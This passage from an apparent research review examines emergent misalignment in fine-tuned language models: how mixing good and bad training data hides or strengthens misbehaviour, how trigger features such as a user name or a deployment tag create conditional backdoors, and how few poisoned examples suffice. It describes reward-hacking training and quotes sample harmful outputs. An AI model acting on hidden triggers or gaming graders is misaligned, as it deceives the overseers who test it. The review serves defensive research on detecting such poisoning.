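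The effect also depends on which model wrote the descriptions. When Tagade and colleagues trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned copy, it became slightly more misaligned than the copy. Descriptions written by the original model had no such effect. A developer who used this method would have to collect the descriptions before the bad training began.

### Good data before or after the bad data

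A developer may discover the problem only after training, when it is too late to mix in good data. Wang and colleagues tested whether further training could repair a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They trained it on secure code in batches of four examples. After 35 steps (they report 120 examples, though 35 batches of four make 140), the misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer.

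Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But by the end of the repair, the model trained on health advice wrote more insecure code, the original habit, than the model trained on secure code. As in the mixing experiments, good data on another subject seems mainly to stop the bad behaviour from spreading.

On a wider set of tests, the repair made all the misaligned behaviours less common, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues caution that light training may not fix other kinds of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that a little misalignment can remain even after further training on 10,000 chat examples and reappear when a prompt resembles the insecure code.

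Tagade and colleagues repeated the repair with larger datasets and five random seeds. They trained misaligned models on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions or a self-recognition task, in which the model reads two summaries and picks the one it wrote. For GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular tastes, the average misalignment score over their four tests fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 with every dataset. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.03.

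The choice of good data mattered more in the two open models. Correct financial and medical advice repaired Qwen2.5 32B the most, and the self-recognition task repaired it the least. The advice also worked best in Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, but recovery was less complete.

Giving the good data first was less reliable and could make a model more vulnerable, even though the same examples can repair a model when they come last. When Tagade and colleagues trained Qwen on correct financial or medical advice and then on risky financial advice, the model ended up more misaligned than one trained only on the risky advice. Of the preparations they tested, only the self-recognition task never made the outcome substantially worse.

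### Does answer length explain the fast recovery?

*An Emergent Mirage* challenges the idea that a few good examples remove misalignment. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on risky advice again. At first the results looked even better than those for GPT-4o, because the model recovered within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

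The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the recovered model again. The trend was similar for bad medical advice.

Answer length could affect recovery in at least two ways. The model has more text to learn from in 40 long answers than in 40 short ones. Training on long answers also teaches the model a style, and a model that has switched to long, careful answers may score well for that reason alone. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

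The evidence supports a narrower objection than the paper's abstract makes. According to the abstract, rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but the results mainly show that the recovered model had not become resistant to bad data. The paper doesn't state how much slower recovery became, and the caption to its length-matched results still describes the model realigning soon afterwards.

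The objection casts doubt on the speed of GPT-4o's recovery. If the secure code was longer than the insecure code, the extra length could have caused some of the improvement in those 35 steps. An experiment using secure and insecure code of the same length would settle this, especially if it also trained a misaligned model on long answers unrelated to safety.

The objection is much weaker against the claim that good data can reverse misalignment at all. In Tagade and colleagues' self-recognition task, the whole answer is the digit 1 or 2, and training on 2,000 of these examples returned GPT-4.1 almost to its original score. Longer answers can't have caused that recovery. But the recovery took far more examples than the 40 or 120 in the other experiments, so it doesn't show that good data works quickly.

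In the length-matched experiments, a second round of bad data brought the misalignment back, so developers also can't assume that a repaired model is protected. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training, when few good examples remain to undo the damage.

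## Can good data hide the misalignment or make it stronger?

Good data can both hide misalignment and make it stronger. A model trained on a mixture of good and bad examples may pass the usual test but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples. In some experiments, this hidden misbehaviour was more frequent after training on the mixture than after training on the bad data alone. Dubiński and colleagues call misbehaviour that depends on this resemblance conditional misalignment. The prompt feature that sets it off, called the trigger, appears with the bad examples in training but not with the good ones.

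### Insecure code mixed with chat

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of Betley and colleagues' insecure code and ordinary chat, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data. They then asked the models the usual 8 questions, both with no system prompt and with a coding prompt containing instructions to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string (a piece of text inside a program). The coding prompt included no harmful request, and GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it before this training.

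| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o looked safe on the standard questions even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. Under the coding prompt, cutting that share from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by only about a tenth, and GPT-4.1's by just over a quarter. Models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers under that prompt.

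The coding prompt changes the format of the answers, but the misbehaviour is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment and includes harmful advice and support for extreme views. Misalignment also rose when the researchers placed the question inside the code of a web application or left blanks for the answer in a code template. It rose less when they added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

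The chat data probably reduced the misalignment under coding prompts too, though much less than on ordinary questions. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, hints of programming raised the misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. They used different hints, so the 65% is only roughly comparable to the 25.0% in the table. Still, the increase shows that the misalignment is linked to programming even without good data.

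The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the trigger was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which few testers would think to check.

### Questions on which more bad data does less harm

Averaged over the 8 questions, misalignment under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the pattern differed on some questions. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish, for example, misaligned answers became less common at some higher shares. On other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share.

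To check whether chance explained this, they trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. Choosing the highest and lowest points after seeing a curve makes such a gap easier to find, so the exact shape of any one curve is less certain than the overall rise. But a developer who tests with only one or two questions could easily conclude that a mixture is safer than it is.

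### Poisonous fish recipes

Chat and code differ in subject, format and style, so a model has many ways to tell them apart. Dubiński and colleagues also built a dataset in which the good and bad examples differ mainly in one respect. The good examples are normal recipes without fish or seafood, and the bad ones are fish and seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves. The users' requests are equally innocent in both.

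To test the models, they wrote a second version of each standard question with a reference to fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes in the training data, GPT-4o gave these misaligned answers:

| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Being bored | 0% | 8.7% |
| Guests from history for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

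These three questions were selected from eight, and the researchers sampled about 100 answers to each, so the 1.4% could be a single answer. The pattern across questions is more convincing, because the fish and sea versions produced more misalignment on average at every share tested, in both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

The good data hid the misalignment less completely in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of poisonous recipes, but its appendix describes noticeable misalignment in GPT-4.1's answers to several of these questions, even at 10%.

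In the recipe data, unlike the mixtures of wrong and correct health advice, the name of the dish indicates whether the answer will be bad. A model can therefore fit every example by behaving badly when fish is involved and well otherwise, and GPT-4o learned to do roughly that. Its bad behaviour then extended beyond recipes to anything involving the sea.

### Giving the good data afterwards

Training on good data after the bad data left much less conditional misalignment than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good chat. After 10,000 good examples, the misalignment rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% under the coding prompt. The model also did about as well on a truthfulness test as it had before any of this training.

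The 0.41% rate with the coding prompt is about ten times the rate without it, but it is based on few misaligned answers. Three models answered 8 questions 100 times each, for 2,400 answers in total, so the two rates correspond to about ten misaligned answers and one. In the model the paper examines most closely, all the misaligned answers under the coding prompt came from two questions. Results from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 support the finding that some misalignment remains, in DeepSeek-V3.1's case even after about 43,000 good examples. The result also held when the good data came from Alpaca.

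The order of training seems to matter a great deal. If the first stage used all 6,000 examples of insecure code, bad data made up about 38% of GPT-4o's training data across the two stages. In the mixed training, bad-data shares between 20% and 90% led to 22% to 25% misalignment under the same prompt, around 50 times as much as after the two-stage training. This factor is rough because the total amount of data may have differed between the two designs. The gap probably exists because mixed training keeps reinforcing the bad coding habit until the last step, while later training on chat lets it fade.

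### When good data strengthens the effect

In the experiments so far, good data hid misalignment that the bad data could produce by itself. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which the bad data caused little misalignment until they added good data.

One was the reward-hacking experiment with 970 training examples, in which misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 15.7% when a fifth of the examples were bad but only 6.7% when all of them were. In each bad example, the assistant exploits the stated scoring rule of a small task. For instance, when it is asked to define "genetic algorithm" and scored on the proportion of technical words, it lists technical words without defining the term. The inoculation prompt stated that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The good examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

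Clarke and colleagues measured these rates by asking the trained Qwen3-8B models 56 unrelated questions. The original model, without this training, had a rate of 4.3%. In one misaligned answer, the model trained on 194 bad and 776 good examples told a worried relative that a small child who might have swallowed a button battery would be fine.

Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the mixed model's rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training. Under a new prompt that resembled the grading-script prompt but didn't mention grading, the rate was 9.5%. So neither the usual test nor a test of the bad examples in isolation would have revealed the problem.

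Longer training can't explain the increase, because every run had the same number of steps. The researchers reported each run at the stage where its misalignment was highest, which raised the rates by only about one point in models trained on good data alone. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more good examples from that of fewer bad ones, because good examples replaced bad ones. Training a model on the 194 bad examples alone would help separate the two effects.

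### German answers from lists of numbers

Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the bad examples fixed. It uses subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data with no visible connection to the trait. This usually works only if both started as the same model.

The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contain no German, only digits and punctuation. For the good data, they had the same model continue lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. (Answering in German isn't harmful, but it is easy to measure.)

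A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on Michael's 5,000 lists never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 good ones, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time, and users with other names 0% of the time. Gemma 3 4B, trained on 15,000 bad lists, went from 0% to 98.7% with the largest amount of good data.

Adding data also adds training steps, so Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the 5,000 bad lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. Even training on 100,000 bad lists without good ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

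With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all the lists were good, 58.7% when 30% were bad, and 0% when all were bad. In a second set of runs, the rate was 36.7% when 30% were bad and peaked when 35% were bad. The rise and fall is therefore well supported, but the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

### Old bird names

The effect doesn't depend on hidden traces in number lists. Clarke and colleagues also trained models to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book. Earlier work had found that such training can make GPT-4.1 answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The requests answered with outdated names began with the user name "Michael". The good examples had other user names, and their answers were bird names from the same book that are still in use.

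After training on 600 old names alone, Qwen3-8B gave answers with a 19th-century character to 8.1% of unrelated questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 good examples raised the rate to 71.9%. For Gemma, the rate reached 77.3%, while other users rarely got such answers.

These percentages are probably too high, because the judge model was lenient. When a person checked 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century character. Many of the others contained scraps of old-fashioned language, but those scraps appeared only in answers to Michael, so the judge's leniency can't explain why the effect depended on the name.

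### Matched and unrelated good data

The good data strengthened the effect most when it differed from the bad data only in the trigger and the bad behaviour. In the reward-hacking experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the share of bad examples at 20% and changed only the source of the good ones.

| Good data | Misalignment rate under the grading-script prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
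| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Maths word problems | 6.0% |
| None (all examples bad) | 6.7% |

Alpaca probably had some effect here because the reward-hacking tasks are also short, general requests, such as writing a poem. In the experiments with number lists and bird names, general instructions had no effect by themselves. Replacing half of the good number lists with these instructions lowered the German rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. Unrelated data can therefore weaken the effect without removing it.

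Small differences in the matched data also mattered. In sets of 200 old bird names and 4,800 good examples, Qwen's 19th-century rate was about 40% when the good examples named different birds, 60.1% when they gave the modern names of the same birds, and 77.5% after the researchers corrected five mistakes in their list of modern names.

Clarke and colleagues also had a misaligned model write the number lists. It sought power when the user was called Michael and behaved normally otherwise. A fresh model trained on a mixture of its lists for Michael and for other users gave Michael misaligned answers up to 74.6% of the time. When the untouched model wrote the lists for other users instead, the figure was 33.6%. The misaligned model's lists for other users presumably matched the lists for Michael more closely, because the same model wrote both.

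### Bad data that already works alone

Good data didn't strengthen the misalignment from risky financial advice, because the advice misaligned the model on its own. After training on 1,500 pieces of this advice, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 general instructions lowered that to between 3.4% and 6.4%, around the original model's 4.8%.

The result was very different when the bad examples had a trigger. Clarke and colleagues added a system prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil to the 1,500 pieces of bad advice. They again mixed in 30,000 general instructions, this time without the system prompt, so bad data made up less than 5% of the total. Misalignment was 3.3% to 5.4% on prompts without the trigger and 49% to 54% on prompts with it.

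The evil prompt could produce some harmful answers simply because it calls for them, but a meaningless trigger also worked. When 6,000 training examples of bad advice had the system prompt "Deployment: mk-2f", misalignment was about 39% to 44% with this tag and at most 3.6% without it. A label that records which team supplied a batch of data could presumably act as a trigger too.

Good data is therefore most likely to strengthen misalignment when the bad data causes little of it alone and the two kinds of data closely resemble each other. Dubiński and colleagues' mixture of code and chat meets neither condition, which fits their finding that average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code.

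### How few bad examples are enough?

Good data couldn't make up for having too few bad examples. Clarke and colleagues used 100,000 good number lists throughout and varied the number of bad ones. Each figure below is the average of three Qwen3-8B runs, measured at the end of training.

| Bad lists | Share of the training set | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
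| 650 | 0.6% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |

The minimum of about 500 applies to this task, this model and a batch size of 128. In another set of three runs with 500 bad lists, only one run ever produced German answers. With batches of 64 or fewer, none did. Adding more good data also weakened the attack at this level. The share of German answers reached 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 good lists, but 0% and 2% in two runs with 200,000.

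Clarke and colleagues point out that the minimum is close to the level at which each batch contains one bad example on average. This could explain why 194 examples were enough in the reward-hacking experiment, where each full batch contained about 25 of them. But this isn't a general rule, because the effect was also strong in the largest bird-name mixtures, which had less than one bad example for every two batches.

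### A formula for the strengthening effect

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a small statistical model. Every bad number list contains a task (continuing the list) and a trigger (the name Michael), so the bad data alone doesn't determine which one goes with the German trait. If the language model links the trait to the task, its answers to ordinary questions stay in English, because those questions contain no number lists. Good lists rule out this link because they contain the same task without the trait.

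Let *b*₁ be the fraction of the trait that the language model links to the task, and *b*₂ the fraction it links to the trigger. There are *n*ₚ bad examples and *n*_c good ones. Apart from random noise, training then amounts to choosing *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise

*n*ₚ(1 − *b*₁ − *b*₂)² + (*a* + *q n*_c)*b*₁² + *c b*₂²

The first term measures how badly the model fits the bad examples. The second is the penalty for linking the trait to the task, and the third is the penalty for linking it to the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training resists each link, measured in number of examples. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the task is a prominent feature of the prompt and a name is a minor one. The number *q* ranges from 0, for good data unrelated to the task, to 1, for a perfect match.

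At the minimum, the following three quantities are equal:

*n*ₚ(1 − *b*₁ − *b*₂) = (*a* + *q n*_c)*b*₁ = *c b*₂

So the fraction linked to the task is *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c) times *b*₂, and the fraction that the model fails to learn is *c*/*n*ₚ times *b*₂. Together with *b*₂ itself, these fractions must add up to 1. Clarke and colleagues write *L* for *b*₂, which gives

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c))

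*L* is the strength of the trait on an ordinary question that contains the trigger. Adding bad examples shrinks the term *c*/*n*ₚ, and adding matched good examples shrinks the last term. The table uses *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1.

| Bad examples | Good examples | Linked to the trigger (*L*) | Linked to the task | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
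| 200 | 20,000 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

In the first row, *c*/*n*ₚ is 0.3 and *c*/*a* is 30, so *L* is 1/31.3. The model has learned nearly all of the trait but linked it to number lists, where the test can't detect it. Adding 100,000 good examples cuts the last term from 30 to 0.015, which raises *L* to 1/1.315. With 200 bad examples, *c*/*n*ₚ is 7.5, so no amount of good data can raise *L* above 1/8.5. If the good data is unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at its starting value.

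Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration and did not fit them to their results, so it is a coincidence that *L* is 0.76 where the German rate was 72.0%. *L* also isn't a percentage of answers. The formula gives 0.21 for 400 bad lists and 0.25 for 500, both with 100,000 good ones, while the measured rate rose from 0% to 18%. The formula would fit these rates only if the trait had to reach a certain strength before it showed in the answers.

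### Evidence for the explanation

Clarke and colleagues demonstrated the mistaken link to the task in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled digits from 5 to 9. The network linked the wrong label mostly to the kind of digit. It classified 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 as 7s even without the patch, but only 9.8% of the higher digits with it.

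After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4, the network classified 60.5% of the higher digits as 7s when they had the patch, and almost none when they didn't. When the researchers added more of the higher digits instead, the rate fell to 6.2%, so extra data alone doesn't explain the change.

Activations in the German experiment show the same pattern. In a model trained on 100,000 bad lists, prompts from any user shifted the activations slightly towards those of a model instructed to speak German, and prompts from Michael shifted them about twice as far. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists plus 100,000 good ones, the shift for Michael was six times as large as in the first model, and the shift for other users was almost unrelated to German. The measurements cover only one model of each kind.

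### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for batches, so it can't explain why extra good data hurt when there were only 500 bad lists. It also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Clarke and colleagues normally used AdamW, which adapts the size of the change for each weight. Gemma never learned to answer in German when they used plain gradient descent, which doesn't make this adjustment. The formula doesn't cover training without adapters either. In that setting, Gemma learned the trait quickly but lost it again in six of nine runs.

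A larger problem with the formula is that enough bad data can produce the trait without any good data. Gemma began answering Michael in German after about 50,000 bad lists and no good ones, and did so every time after 200,000. Under the formula, *L* should stay near zero without good lists, however many bad ones there are. The formula also wrongly implies that more data of both kinds always strengthens the trait. With lists from the misaligned model, misalignment was 70% after 4,743 bad and 95,257 good lists, but 26% after 150,000 of each.

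All the language-model experiments used Qwen3-8B or Gemma 3 4B, so it is unknown whether good data strengthens the effect in larger models.

### Removing or diluting the trigger

If the model needs a trigger to tell bad examples from good ones, removing the trigger should help. When Clarke and colleagues deleted names such as "Michael" from all the number lists, the German rate fell to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, such as templates and tags, before combining datasets. They haven't tested this on realistic data, where a developer may not know which feature matters. Some datasets, such as the fish recipes, also have no label to delete.

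Another option is to put good examples under the trigger too. *Don't Inoculate Everything* compares ways of applying an inoculation prompt when only some of the training data is bad. Mistakenly adding the prompt to some good examples did little damage, and could even reduce the bad behaviour under that prompt by weakening the association between the prompt and the behaviour. Leaving the prompt off bad examples was much worse, because the bad behaviour then spread quickly to other prompts.

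In the same experiments, leaving the inoculation prompt off the good examples substantially reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other prompts, even when distinct good examples made up only 1% of the data and the model saw them repeatedly. But in Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment, the same arrangement strengthened misalignment under the prompt. A developer who uses it should therefore test the model under the inoculation prompt and under similar prompts.

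## Does more varied rule-breaking produce broader misalignment?

More varied rule-breaking may produce broader misalignment, but the effect looks small. The best evidence is one experiment by Nadaf, who spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one. Misaligned answers became somewhat more probable, but a judge model's ratings of the trained models' actual answers did not confirm the difference.

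A set of bad examples can be made more varied in at least three ways. It can contain more distinct examples of one act, such as 6,000 different pieces of bad car advice instead of 600. It can cover more domains, such as cars, health and money. Or it can break more kinds of rules, such as by combining bad advice with privacy violations and cheating on tests.

More examples of one act seem to add little once there are a few hundred. Paulo and colleagues found that 5,900 pieces of bad career advice misaligned a model no more than about 295 did. In Nadaf's experiment, which is also the main test of training on more domains, using all the data for a domain instead of a quarter of it barely changed the result. Nobody appears to have varied the number of rules broken while keeping the amount of bad data fixed.

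### The same amount of bad data in four domains

Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad replies from four domains: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Each full-size training set had 230,447 tokens (words or word fragments) of bad replies, either all from one domain or split equally among the four. Nadaf matched the sets by tokens because replies in some domains are more than twice as long as in others. Nadaf also kept the number of training steps the same, so the mixture didn't get longer training.

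The main measure was the average log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers, which is one of the two parts of the log-probability margin. It is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat means an answer is about 2.7 times as probable. The test used 52 distinct questions, none related to the training domains.

When all the bad data came from one domain, the measure rose by between 111.8 nats (code) and 120.8 nats (medicine), with an average of 117.7. When the same amount of bad data was split over four domains, the measure rose by 128.2 nats, about 10.6 nats (9%) more than the single-domain average.

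Nadaf wanted to know whether the domains reinforce each other, so that training on them together does more than their separate effects combined. That sum isn't a usable baseline, because it is far higher than any model in the experiment reached. Training on a quarter of the budget in a single domain raised the measure by 109 to 123 nats, and the four rises add up to 472. Nadaf therefore used two other controls.

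The first control is a mechanical merge. Nadaf trained a separate adapter on each domain's quarter of the data, then added the four weight changes together without further training:

Δ*W* = Δ*W*(code) + Δ*W*(medicine) + Δ*W*(finance) + Δ*W*(sports)

If each domain contributed separately, the merged adapter should behave like one trained jointly on all four domains. Both used the same examples, which matters because individual examples differ so much in influence. The jointly trained adapter scored 12.6 nats higher than the merged one (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0).

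The second control tests whether varied training data raises the measure even when the data is harmless. Nadaf trained a model on four harmless datasets, with the same budget and even split as the bad mixture. Two were secure code and good medical advice, and the other two were technical questions and answers, because no comparable harmless data existed for finance and sports. The model trained on the bad mixture scored 13.0 nats higher than the one trained on the harmless mixture, with an interval of 8.5 to 17.5.

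| Training | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Change in the full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad domains together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four bad adapters merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Four harmless datasets together | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

### How much do the controls establish?

The extra 12.6 nats are about a tenth of the mixture's total rise. Before the experiment, Nadaf set the threshold for a large effect at 40% of the effect of a single domain, or 47.3 nats. The extra rise is reliably above zero but well below that threshold. The agreement between the two controls is weaker evidence than it looks, because the merged model and the harmless one happened to score almost the same and subtracting either had to give a similar result.

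Merging seems to have damaged the adapters, since the merged model scored below three of the four it was made from. Nadaf argues from this that adding weights can't have produced the surplus. That seems right, but the damage also makes the merged model easy to beat, and some of the 12.6-nat gap could be damage that joint training avoids. The mixture was only 5.3 nats ahead of the best adapter trained on a quarter of the budget.

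Nadaf answers that the harmless mixture was also trained jointly, so it avoided the same damage and still fell short of the bad mixture. However, this comparison shows only that bad content matters with four domains. Showing that the number of domains matters would require the gap between bad and harmless data to grow as domains are added. The experiment has no harmless single-domain run, so the gap could be just as large with one domain.

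The result also depends on whether one uses the full margin or only its misaligned half. The full margin subtracts the rise for aligned answers, which became more probable in every run. Aligned answers rose least in the merged model, so the jointly trained model falls 9.2 nats below it on the full margin, reversing their order. The difference in the comparison with harmless data keeps its direction but shrinks to 6.3 nats. Nadaf chose the misaligned half as the primary measure in advance, so it was not picked afterwards for giving the more favourable result. But the reversal is still a weakness, because a model's behaviour depends on how probable its bad answers are relative to its good ones. Nadaf could not explain why the aligned answers rose.

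The judged answers don't settle whether more varied rule-breaking produces broader misalignment. The model trained on four bad domains gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on the harmless mixture, so the bad content clearly increased misalignment. The single-domain models averaged 15.4%, which is 11.5 percentage points lower than the four-domain model. That difference is not strong evidence that variety increases misalignment (*p* = 0.15), but with only 52 questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

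Results for pairs of domains make the pattern less clear, because which combination looks worse depends on the measure. A model trained on code and financial advice gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time, more than the model trained on all four domains. On the log-probability measure, however, only the finance and sports pair did better than its merged adapters, by 6.0 nats, and neither of the two pairs that included code did.

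These results all come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and most of the single-domain results rest on one seed. Nadaf also had no usable measure of how well each model had learned its training data, so the model trained on the mixture may simply have learned its data better. The claim about reinforcement is less safe than Nadaf's practical advice, which is that developers shouldn't expect a fixed amount of bad data to become harmless when it is spread over more subjects.

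### Subtle and obvious errors

Misalignment can depend on the kind of bad example as well as the number of subjects covered. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, the model wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

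On average, models trained on subtle errors were slightly more misaligned than models trained on obvious ones, possibly because subtle errors look like deliberate deception and cartoonish ones look like jokes. The scoring may also have contributed, because the grader treats absurd answers as incoherent, and Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, so some of their worst behaviour probably didn't count.

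In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, whether subtle or obvious errors did more damage depended on the share of bad data. Subtle errors did more when 90% of the answers were wrong, and obvious ones did more at 75%.

Bad advice misaligned Wang and colleagues' models to a similar degree whatever its subject, which is a reason to expect little extra misalignment from adding subjects. If bad car advice already makes a model give bad answers about money and politics, adding bad financial advice has less left to change.

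### The same content in another format

Changing the format of bad training data can affect broad misalignment more than changing its subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested this by putting datasets into new formats while keeping their content. In one example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly says it disqualifies them. The rewritten version presents the same bad advice as a programming task. The researchers also rewrote unpopular music tastes as code, and insecure code as requests for advice.

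The code versions caused much less misalignment than the advice versions, with an average difference of 52.5%. Insecure code may therefore seem like a mild kind of rule-breaking partly because its format doesn't match the test questions. Rewriting can also change the tone as well as the format, since a line of code has less room to sound persuasive or reckless.

### Distance from the training data

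A test prompt's format and subject both affect how similar it is to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that later harm tended to be lower for prompts farther from that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The average was −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code and tested on 2,000 unselected prompts.

Zhang and colleagues offer some independent support. They used each test prompt's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts, though some of that may reflect features of the question that matter with any training data. The researchers also found that when test prompts overlapped more with the training prompts, fine-tuning tended to shift their activations in more similar directions.

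Distance is much less useful for predicting how harm scores vary between wordings of one question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that when a few random tokens were added to the end of the standard questions, harm scores for the same question differed by 50 to 75 points out of 100. The scores' correlation with distance was close to zero, between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the harm scores of other prompts predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore get a misleading result even on a question close to the bad data.

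It isn't obvious how to apply this distance to varied training data. The distance is 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the prompt's activations and the average training activations. Suppose half the bad data is medical and half is code, and their activations have equal length and are at right angles. A typical medical prompt is at distance 0 from the medical average but about 0.29 (1 − cos 45°) from the average of the mixture. A prompt halfway between medicine and code is at distance 0 from the mixture's average, although it doesn't closely resemble either kind of training example.

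In that case, the distance to the nearest domain might predict harm better. The published correlations all come from models trained on one dataset, so they don't show which distance to use. If distance to the nearest domain is the better predictor, each new domain adds another region of prompts where the model is likely to misbehave. That would fit the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found on prompts resembling the bad data.

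### Wider misalignment, or more of the test covered?

A higher average on a test doesn't prove that variety makes misalignment spread further. Suppose a test has two questions. Training on finance raises the log-probability of a bad answer by 130 nats on the first question and 110 on the second, while training on sports raises it by 110 and 130. Each model averages 120. A model trained on both could reach 130 on each question, and so average 130, without doing worse on either question than the worse of the two single-domain models did on that question.

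In this example, the more varied training data only covers more of the test questions. To show that variety broadens misalignment, an experiment would have to compare the mixture-trained model, on each question, with whichever single-domain model is most misaligned on that question. Nadaf's averages of 128.2 for the mixture and 117.7 for the single domains are consistent with either explanation. Removing questions about the training domains helps, but a question can still be closer to one dataset than another in its format or the kind of answer it requires.

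The kind of answer matters because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads less easily between tasks than between subjects, although advice and tutoring affected each other strongly. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* calls the general idea data-mediated transfer, meaning that the structure of the bad data determines where the misbehaviour spreads.

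To control similarity exactly, Askin and colleagues also built an artificial language and trained a small model on it from scratch. Each prompt is a sequence of steps written in made-up tokens. The domain determines which steps can occur and in what order, and the task determines which steps the model must return. In one task, the "aligned" answer is the last step and the "misaligned" answer is the first. The model first learned the aligned answers for every task in every domain, then the misaligned ones for one task in one domain.

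The change spread more to similar domains and tasks, and task similarity mattered more than domain similarity. It also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well. Nothing in this language is harmful, so the experiment tests how a habit spreads, but not effects that depend on malice or intent.

These results suggest that adding a new task to the bad data should widen misalignment more than adding a new subject. Nadaf's mixture contains three subjects of advice and one different task, coding. The high judged rate for the code and finance pair fits this prediction, but the log-probability results go against it, because the only pair with a surplus combined two kinds of advice.

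The benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built is better suited to separating wider misalignment from better coverage. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery of the user and help with weapons. Before testing a model, it removes every item whose subject appears in the model's training data. It then measures the change in each behaviour as

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

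where *r* is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18/0.90, or 0.2.

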